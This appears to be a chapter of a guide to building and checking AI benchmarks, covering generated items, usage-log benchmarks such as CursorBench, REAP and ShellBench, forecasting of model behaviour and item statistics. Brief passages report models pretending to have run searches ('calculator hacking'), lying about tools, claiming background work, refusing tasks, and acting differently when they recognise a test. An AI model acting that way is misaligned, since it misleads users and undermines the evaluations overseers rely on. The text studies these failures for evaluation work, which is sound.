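Models don't always score higher on questions written by their own family. On BenchBench's English computer science items, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on the rest, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower. Difficulty explains only about a third of Claude's gap, since the twelve models averaged 86% on Claude's questions and about 89% on the others. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found several causes of bias, and found that some models did worse than expected on generated tests in general. Taking a few points off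 the generator's score would therefore be an unwise way to correct for the bias.

SLS-Bench shows how hard it is to tell, once a test has been built, whether it favors models related to the one that wrote it. GPT-5.2 wrote the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 on it by 12 points when both use high reasoning effort. On o11y-bench, a test of related tasks from the software company Grafana Labs, the lead is 4 points. Biased grading probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because one of the two graders was a Claude model and both ranked the models almost identically. The larger lead could come from having a related model write the test, or from a real difference between the two kinds of task. It would have been easier to tell if several companies' models had written the items and scores had been reported separately for each writer.

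### Do generated items rank models as human-written ones do?

Gill and colleagues gave the human-written and generated versions of both reading tests to the same five models. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a "not" or a "without" implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
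| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first. Some of that change may be noise, since the samples were small and the CondaQA scores were already close.

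In a blind comparison, language researchers often preferred the generated questions to the human-written ones because the generated questions followed the guidelines more closely. The human-written CondaQA questions were also longer. A reviewer who checks only whether items follow the guidelines can therefore approve a set that is much too easy.

Majurski and Matuszek report a more favourable result. Across 12 sets of questions, the order of models on generated items had a rank correlation of 0.91 with their order on human-written ones. Accuracy scores correlated less strongly, at 0.74. But a language model had first reworded nearly all the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, which may have made them more like the generated ones. The models also ranged from very small to very large, and almost any reasonable test will put such models in roughly the right order.

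The same problem affects the comparison of SLS-Bench with OpenRCA, which uses data from real systems. The rank correlation is 0.90, but it covers only five models, two of which swapped places. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, and one of these differed greatly between the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 on SLS-Bench and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano scored 0.28, but on OpenRCA they scored 0.22 and 0.20 when partly correct answers were counted.

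How well generated questions work also depends on what the developer wants to compare. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examines systems that look up documents before answering. Generated questions ranked different search settings much as human questions did, but they ranked the language models that write the answers inconsistently. One explanation is that the search settings all used the same language model, so differences in style couldn't affect their order. The generated questions were also simpler than the human ones, and they may have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote them.

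On this evidence, generated items are reasonably safe for comparing versions of one system or models of very different strength, but much less reliable for choosing between two leading models, as buyers often want to do. In BenchBench, the generated sets also preserved the usual ranking much better in some fields than in others.

### A grid with a missing row

The firm generates its items on a grid. It lists four users (the owner, a clerk, an outside accountant and an auditor), five intents (such as finding an entry, explaining a difference or listing unmatched receipts), and three levels of difficulty (matching amounts, amounts that differ because of a tip or exchange rate, and one payment for several receipts). With 50 items for each of the 60 combinations, the set has 3,000 items.

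Suppose a supplier starts asking for a deposit first and the balance later. One receipt now matches two entries in the ledger, a case that the grid used to generate the test items doesn't include. If these receipts make up 8% of the firm's work, and the model gets 90% of the grid's cases right but only 20% of the new ones, its true success rate is 0.92 × 90 + 0.08 × 20, or about 84%. The generated set gives 90%, with a margin of error of about 1 point either way by the usual formula. Generating ten times as many items from the same grid would shrink the margin to about a third of a point, but the score would still be about 6 points too high.

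A small sample of real receipts would probably reveal the missing case. If 8% of receipts involve a deposit, the chance that 50 drawn at random from this month's pile include none is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. A clerk can try to assign each sampled receipt to a cell of the grid. Any receipt that doesn't fit shows where the grid needs another row, and the firm can then generate as many receipts with deposits as it likes.

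## Items built from usage logs

If the firm's clerks already used an AI assistant, the receipts with deposits would have turned up in its usage log, so nobody would have had to think of them. The log would also contain requests that an item writer would be unlikely to invent, such as a photo with the message "which one??" or three lines of a bank statement with no other text.

These requests need more work before they can be used as test items. To answer "which one??", a model needs the photo, the ledger as it stood that afternoon and anything the clerk had already explained. The log contains the assistant's answer, but that may have been wrong. The firm has to get the clerks' permission, remove private details, group the messages by task, draw a sample, rebuild the files, find a correct answer and decide how to grade.

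WildBench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks from 2024, use difficult prompts picked from large collections of chatbot conversations and have a language model judge the replies. This approach works when the prompt contains everything a model needs. As Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealClawBench*, chat-based sets generally don't rebuild the user's files or check what state an agent leaves them in.

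### Permission and private details

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, salaries and quarrels with landlords, so anyone who builds items from a log needs the users' permission. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses requests from people who had also opted in and had been told not to disclose private information.

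Such conditions affect what the log contains. People who know that researchers will read a conversation are probably less likely to ask about a private matter such as a debt. A company's exclusions can matter even more. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore not include, for example, a clerk uploading a receipt through an Enterprise account.

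Removing identifying details is difficult when the task depends on them. If a program deletes every supplier name from a receipt, nobody can match the receipt to the ledger. The firm would have to give each supplier its own invented name and use it throughout. For RealClawBench, Lv and colleagues rewrote the requests, cleaned the files and replaced private online services with stand-ins where possible, and rejected tasks when this wasn't possible.

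Some benchmarks built from usage logs publish their cleaned items but not the logs, and ShellBench can't release its logs either. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the items resemble the original requests.

### Finding the tasks in the log

ShellBench started with 10,456,576 requests to personal assistants. A model converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a standard algorithm grouped requests with similar numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups. It rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the other 233. Using only the largest groups excludes requests that few people make, such as contesting a dead parent's tax bill, regardless of how important they are to those people.

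Coding logs are hard to turn into test items because one task may be spread over many messages. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SessionFarmer, a system that builds test items from recorded work with coding agents. In 87.6% of its tasks, the developer added or changed requirements after the first message, and about 14% of tasks extended over several conversations. If an item used only the first message, its tests would check for things the prompt doesn't mention, as the tests in many SWE-bench items do.

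When a developer commits code, the recorder lists every conversation open at that moment, including any that were about something else. SessionFarmer therefore keeps a conversation only if a language model can cite a specific message or edit in it that led to the code change.

### Keeping one session in 400

Most logged sessions are unusable. RealClawBench began with 110,170 sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can edit files and run commands. About 76,000 involved tools. Removing noise and repeated requests left 40,713, a quality screen left 6,995, and the finished set has 281 items, about one for every 390 original sessions. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept 109 of 11,260 coding sessions, about one in 100.

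Filters that remove this many candidates can easily change the mix of tasks. Lv and colleagues therefore drew their candidates before the final quality filter and reserved some places for rare categories. A weighted score can correct for the resulting overrepresentation of those categories. They then compared the finished items with the 76,000 tool-using sessions on task type, number of user messages, tools available and tools used. The largest difference was 0.045, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

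That is reassuring about the four things they compared. But they also removed every task that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement, and the comparison wouldn't detect that loss, because making a report look better may take an agent as many messages and tools as converting it to PDF.

### Rebuilding the user's situation

Meta keeps its code in one enormous shared repository. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *REAP* that they can't simply restore an old version to recreate a task, because code search covers only recent versions and some tools expire after 30 days. Instead, they take the current code and undo the one change that the developer made in response to the request. If later changes conflict with this, they drop the task. More and more old tasks become unusable as the code changes, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones.

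Developers also use programs installed on their own machines, which a project's files may not list. SessionFarmer finds these by having a model read the commands in the log. Because the model might list a program that was never mentioned, a separate check confirms that each name appears in the conversation.

For coding tasks, the committed code can serve as the reference solution because the person who had the problem accepted it. People sometimes accept mediocre code, so SessionFarmer drops a task if the committed code fails a quality review. Tasks may also lack tests. In SessionFarmer's public benchmark, 57.9% of the reference solutions changed no test files.

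A model therefore writes the tests. The system checks that they fail solutions with deliberate faults and pass correct solutions written by a model that hasn't seen the reference solution. This process raised the tests' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 9 points.

Conversations are harder to rebuild than files. In the coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected, users pushed back against the agent's work in nearly every other turn. A new model will act differently from the original agent, so the users' logged replies may no longer make sense. For example, "No, the other file" doesn't apply if the new model has already picked the right file.

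In SWE-Together, a language model plays the user. It stays silent by default and raises the original user's points, in their original order, when the new agent's work makes them relevant. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instead generates new replies from the recorded user's aims and conditions. These replies can address mistakes the first agent never made, but the evaluator has to trust a model's prediction of what the user would have said.

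### CursorBench, REAP and ShellBench

Three benchmarks show how much of a log a test can keep:

| | CursorBench | REAP | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the log | Request and committed code | Request and committed code | Subject of the request |
| Prompt | Short and often vague | The developer's exact words | New, with a median of 43 words |
| Files | Often Cursor's own code | Meta's current code with one change undone | Invented, with a median of 188 per task |
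| Grader | AI agents | Tests | Mostly a language model with a rubric |

### CursorBench

Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with its programming tool. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a system called Cursor Blame that traces committed code back to the request that produced it. The request becomes the prompt for a test item, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. Many of the items come from private code, which other companies' models are unlikely to have trained on.

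The prompts are deliberately short and vague. In one item from Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the prompt is an error report followed by the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to notice the mistake. A reviewer for most other benchmarks would have corrected that prompt. Prompts like these can have many acceptable solutions, so Cursor uses AI agents to grade the responses.

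Cursor replaces items every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code, version 3.1 added planning and code review, and version 4.0 added much longer tasks. Replacing items keeps the benchmark close to current use, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on an earlier version and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 61.3% on version 4.1, although the newer model is almost certainly no worse.

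Google's Gemini 4 Neon is first on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1, with a score of 65.4% at $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% at $48.11 per task. The leaderboard doesn't include any GPT-6 model. Epoch AI republishes Cursor's scores, so its copy isn't an independent check.

Cursor also checks CursorBench against its product, where it tracks several measures of how well the agent serves real users and runs controlled experiments, such as removing a search tool. Jain reports that CursorBench's rankings match these measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. This is the right kind of evidence for predictive validity, and few other benchmarks have any. But Jain describes the measures only in general terms, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strong the agreement is.

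Cursor makes models of its own, so Anthropic is generous in calling it "an unusually neutral judge" because its product supports every major model. SpaceXAI has acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the two trained Grok 4.5 together. Cursor acknowledges in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its code accidentally got into the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Keeping the code private had protected the benchmark from other developers, but not from Cursor itself. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for future models.

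### REAP

Jha and colleagues at Meta wanted a pipeline that could run again and again without people checking each item. REAP starts with changes to Meta's code that came out of exactly one conversation with a coding assistant. For the first benchmark, called Harvest, the conversation also had to consist of a single request. A search service then suggests existing tests that the change might affect. Three kinds of filter follow:

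- **Prompts.** A model reads the request and assigns it to one of 17 kinds of task. Tests can't grade some of these, such as explaining code, so REAP drops them. It also drops prompts that identify the finished code change, because an agent could look it up with Meta's internal tools.
- **Tests.** An agent reads each suggested test and discards those that have nothing to do with the changed code.
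- **Stability.** REAP runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs often fail because the test environment is still starting up, so only the third counts. As in SWE-bench, a test has to fail without the change to stay in the set.

The pipeline reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 items. The order of the filters affected how many items remained. An earlier version ran the tests first and discarded irrelevant ones afterwards, which produced only 108 items.

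Two of the researchers checked the first filter on 100 prompts and agreed with it on 87. It had wrongly discarded ten usable prompts and kept three that it should have discarded. Discarding a good prompt is the safer error because it only makes the set smaller. The researchers agreed with the test filter on 43 of 50 cases. Before discussing these cases, they had agreed with each other on only 70% of them, so a test's relevance is partly a matter of opinion.

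Five models, all from before summer 2026, solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about one point. With 132 items, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Jha and colleagues sensibly recommend using Harvest to separate strong models from weaker ones, not to choose among the top three.

Harvest also helped with a decision about the harness. Files of advice about Meta's code raised the score of an agent with basic tools by 6.4 points, but didn't help an agent with better tools. A public benchmark couldn't have shown this, because the advice concerns code that only Meta has.

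The main weakness is that the filters remove requests that were too vague to test, conversations with follow-up messages, and work that the developer abandoned. According to *SWE-chat*, developers most often ask for help understanding existing code, and REAP discards those requests by design. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary work. Half of them also have at most one test that detects the missing change, and a model might pass a single test without doing everything the developer wanted.

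### ShellBench and the dinner reservation

ShellBench uses its log only to choose topics. For each scenario, an independent developer invents the contents of someone's computer, including emails, receipts, calendars, saved web pages and sometimes traps such as phishing messages. Two people must accept these files before the developer writes the task itself. An automated review then assesses the task's difficulty and fairness, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two senior reviewers must both approve the result.

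Ten of the 100 finished tasks have code tests. The other 90 have rubrics with a total of 721 criteria, 381 of which concern safety (for example, not sending private information to the wrong person). An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported the first results in November, from 53,100 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%. A December revision covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra still leads, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%), which costs about a sixth as much per attempt as GPT-6 Astra. In three attempts at the same task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time.

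In one task, the assistant has to look through 180 files to choose a restaurant for someone called Zainab that evening. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it has a private party that night. In the November results, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. In December, 828 of 846 attempts chose correctly, 220 passed, and 518 failed only for that reason. Without the requirement to name files, the December pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

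The prompt asks for "the exact files you used", so a model that leaves them out has failed to follow an instruction. But citing files matters more for an insurance claim than for a dinner recommendation, where few people would want a list of them. Since 77 of the 100 tasks have a criterion of this kind, ShellBench's scores partly measure whether models cite their sources when told to.

The scores also make models look weaker than they are, because a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with eight criteria about 61% of the time, which is close to the top score.

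GPT-6.1 Sol has a worrying number of roles in this benchmark. It described the scenarios, took part in the trial runs, grades 90 of the tasks and ranked third. Human annotators rechecked a sample of its verdicts on individual criteria and confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. One criterion can decide a whole task, so errors at these rates could shift the pass rates considerably. Koc and colleagues didn't check the grades for whole tasks.

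ShellBench's items are much easier to publish than real requests because the people in them are fictional. But only the subjects of the items are based on the log. The developers decided how many files conflict and how well the answer is hidden, so a score of 62.5% doesn't estimate how often an assistant succeeds for the people in the log.

### Can old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

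All three benchmarks rely on the assumption that past requests are a good guide to future use. OpenAI has tested a version of this assumption directly, for unwanted behaviour rather than capability. In a method called Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. The method needs no reference solution, and nobody has to simulate the user because only one reply is new.

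Language models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the newer model's release, the same graders measured these behaviours in real conversations to check the forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, while the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

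When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%), about as often as a coin toss. These cases involve only disallowed content, because the challenging prompts cover nothing else. When Williams and colleagues included the other behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

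The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. Its advantage was mostly in the behaviours that changed a lot, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons. But a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be, so the 92% describes cases that the researchers could only identify afterwards.

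OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

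Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the old conversations themselves were a fairly good guide in this study.

That environment is more complicated for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. It would also be dangerous to run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it does damage. For coding agents, another model therefore imitated the tools' replies. A judge model then compared a real recording with an imitation and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to online services.

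Real conversations are also less likely than standard evaluations to be recognised as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with close to 100% for SWE-bench and other standard evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which matters a great deal when the evaluator wants to know what the model usually does.

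### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Only a developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two to three years old and were with much weaker models.

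WildChat works much less well for agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also report a mean error of only 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories that include these six, so the two figures must be averaged differently, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of the larger one.

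About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% of them the user only says hello. These conversations contain few situations in which a model could claim to have finished a long job it never started.

### What a log leaves out

People stop asking for things that the assistant does badly, so a model's weaknesses gradually disappear from its own log.

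Suppose the firm's clerks handle 75 ordinary receipts and 25 foreign ones each week. The assistant gets 90% of the ordinary receipts right but only 30% of the foreign ones. After a few weeks, the clerks still give it all the ordinary receipts but only five of the foreign ones, and do the other 20 themselves. If the firm then keeps only the cases in which a clerk accepted a correct answer, as a pipeline that relies on committed code roughly does, still fewer foreign receipts remain:

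| | Ordinary | Foreign | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the firm's receipts | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| Receipts in the log | 75 | 5 | 6% |
| Receipts with an accepted answer | 67.5 | 1.5 | 2% |

Suppose a new model gets 80% of the foreign receipts right and is no better at ordinary ones. Its accuracy is 12.5 points higher on all the firm's work, but only about 3 points higher on a random sample of the log and about 1 point higher on the accepted answers, which a set of 200 items couldn't reliably detect. So the firm might well decide not to pay for the model that would have helped it most.

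A pipeline that needs a reference solution will also discard sessions in which the assistant refused a request or the user gave up halfway, if they have no final result, as is often the case. SWE-Together drops sessions in which the user wrote most of the final code, which may include those where the agent was least helpful.

The people in a log may also be unusual. The engineers in CursorBench's log build a coding tool, and Harvest's requests all went to one assistant at one company. Users also learn to phrase requests for the assistant they have, so another model may do worse on those requests simply because they weren't written for it.

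Usage logs also become outdated. A new model will attract new kinds of request that an old log can't contain, and use keeps changing even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of unwanted behaviour often varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this. They concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than the longer period they used.

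Random samples of usage logs often miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million, so developers still have to write prompts designed to provoke it.

The firm can measure how much its log leaves out by comparing the log with all of last year's receipts, including the ones the clerks never showed the assistant. If a quarter of all the receipts are foreign but only 6% of those in the log are, the firm knows to add foreign receipts, which it can take from the ones the clerks matched by hand.

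## Checking items and graders before use

The firm now has 200 items from its clerks, last year's matches, a program and the assistant's log. Some of them are probably faulty, since audits have found fatal flaws in 3% (BenchBench) to 42% (FrontierMath) of a set's items. The same checks work for all four sources.

### Trying out the items

A second clerk can solve each item without seeing the first clerk's answer. If each clerk gets 5% of the items wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on about 19 of the 200, and someone then has to look up only those 19 in the ledger. About half of the disagreements will be the second clerk's mistakes, so the firm shouldn't simply switch to the second answer.

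This check misses mistakes that both clerks make. It also misses cases where the prompt omits something both clerks remember, such as the supplier's two instalments. The second solver should therefore know only what the model will be told.

The grader also needs to be tested on answers whose correct score is known. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists and that the grader accepts it. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as office colleagues, also includes deliberately wrong runs that the grader has to fail.

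Another check is to try to pass the test without doing the task. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the firm's set, a ten-line program that always picks the entry with the nearest amount could pass nearly all the ordinary receipts. These make up 60% of the weighted score, so a model that scores 65% might be only slightly better than the program.

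*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, checks its grading with two fake answers. An empty answer should score near zero, and one that looks complete but has false content should score clearly below real attempts.

Repeated runs show which results are stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16, although its overall score barely changed (the standard deviation was 0.94 on a 100-point scale). An item with varying results may still be sound, because the model may be at the limit of its ability, but if the grader gives different verdicts on the same saved answer, the fault is in the grader.

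Detecting small differences between agents takes many runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement requires about 9 runs of each agent, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36.

More runs don't fix faulty items, so someone has to read the transcripts to find them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. The pass rate alone would have made these refusals look like inability. For ARE-bench, each task's author reads every failed criterion and keeps the task only if the agent really missed something it should have done.

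Logs of successful runs are worth reading too. After evaluating an official τ-bench agent for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers analysed the logs and found that the worked examples in the agent's prompt included real test items. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs, which seems right for any new set of test items.

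### Difficulty and discrimination

Once several models have answered the items, the pattern of passes and failures can point to faulty ones. Here are invented results for five of the firm's items, with the models in order of their scores on the rest of the set, from A (best) to F (worst):

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | Pass rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 0 |
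| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 67% | +1 |
| 3 | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 33% | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% | −1 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0% | 0 |

An item's *difficulty* is usually given as the share of models that pass it, so a higher number means an easier item. Its *discrimination* is how much more often strong models pass it than weak ones. In this table, that is the pass rate of the top two models minus that of the bottom two. With more models, *Learning More from Less* (2026) compares the top and bottom 27%, and other researchers correlate passing the item with the total score.

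Item 2 separates strong models from weak ones well. Weak models do better than strong ones on item 4, which suggests its key is wrong. Suppose the receipt is for a €100 hotel room, and the ledger has a payment of £100 to a stationer and one of £87 to the hotel. If the key lists the £100 payment by mistake, weak models that only match the number will pass, and strong models that choose the hotel payment will fail.

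Item 5 may also have a wrong answer key. If the incorrect answer in the key isn't tempting, no model will give it, and the item will look extremely hard instead of having negative discrimination. Someone should also read the items that every model fails.

Educational testing has rules of thumb for item difficulty and discrimination. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) prefers items that 30% to 90% of students pass and that have a correlation of at least 0.2 with the rest of the test. Question format also affects discrimination. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, the average correlation was 0.608 for multiple-choice questions with one answer but only 0.245 for true/false questions, perhaps because a model can get half of those right by guessing.

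In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of statistic on nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked the 50 items whose results agreed least with those of the other items and had reviewers, mostly subject experts, check them. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 items were flawed.

Some of the flaws were in the grader. One GSM8K question gives prices in the form "$0.25", but the scoring software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's format were marked wrong. Such flaws can change rankings substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after an earlier revision of the set.

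In another case, the prompt was ambiguous. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to see whether the model would write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better.

Negative discrimination is a reason to read an item, but it doesn't by itself justify deleting it. Truong and colleagues show that discrimination should be positive if all the items measure a single ability. In a bookkeeping test, an item with a handwritten receipt may also test how well a model reads handwriting. A model that reasons poorly but reads handwriting well could then pass the item when models that are better at bookkeeping fail.

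### Choosing the most informative items

Difficulty and discrimination are also the b and a of the item response formula, P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), though there a higher b does mean a harder item. How much an item reveals about a model of ability θ is its *information*, a²P(1 − P). Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Here are three invented items and two models, a weak one with θ = −1 and a strong one with θ = 1:

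| Item | a | b | Weak model passes | Strong model passes | Information, weak | Information, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 50% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hard and sharp | 2 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Hard and blunt | 0.3 | 1 | 35% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the strong model, the sharp item is as useful as about ten easy ones or more than 40 blunt ones. For the weak model, the easy item is the most useful of the three. Giving every model the same items therefore wastes many of them.

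In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose each item based on the model's earlier answers. They first estimated a and b for every item in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. A new model answers one item, the program updates its estimate of θ, and the next item is the one with the most information at that estimate. The items get harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

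They tested the method on six models at many points during training. To measure validity, they used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. The table shows by how many places the prediction was wrong on average:

| Items used | Random items, plain accuracy | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
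| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Fifty items chosen by Fluid Benchmarking predicted slightly better than 500 random ones. The method also avoided bad items, because items with wrong answer keys tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. A random selection of 100 items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in Fluid Benchmarking's selection.

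The saving depends on someone else having already run the 102 models on the items. The firm has no such results for its private receipts, and with only 200 items it may as well run them all. The method also works less well for models that are better than all those used to fit it, because items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

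### Too few models, too much alike

School examiners estimate item statistics from thousands of pupils, but benchmark makers often have fewer than 100 models. With only six models, chance alone can make an item look suspicious. If every model has a 50% chance of passing each item, the two strongest will fail and the two weakest will pass on one item in 16, on average. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

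The number of organisations the models come from matters because related models make the same mistakes. If most of the strong models learned the same error from shared training data, they will fail a sound item, and its key will look wrong. An item with a wrong key can also appear to have excellent discrimination if the strong models have memorised that key.

Large collections of results offer some reassurance on this point. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 items stayed relatively stable in a pool of 122 models when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time. Few private evaluations will have nearly that many models.

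### How grading errors shrink a gap

Suppose a model's true success rate is p. The grader wrongly fails a share a of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share b of the incorrect ones. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of the item response formula.) The passes then consist of the correct answers that the grader accepts, p(1 − a), and the incorrect ones that it lets through, (1 − p)b:

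observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

If two models have true rates p₁ and p₂ and the error rates are the same for both, the b at the front cancels when we subtract:

observed gap = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the factor is 0.7:

| | True rate | Correct and passed | Incorrect but passed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 72% | 4% | 76% |
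| Model 2 | 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| Gap | 20 points | | | 14 points |

The better model loses 4 points and the worse one gains 2, so the measured gap is only 0.7 times its real size. The firm therefore needs about twice as many items to detect it (1/0.7² is 2.04).

If the firm knows a and b, it can reverse the formula:

p = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

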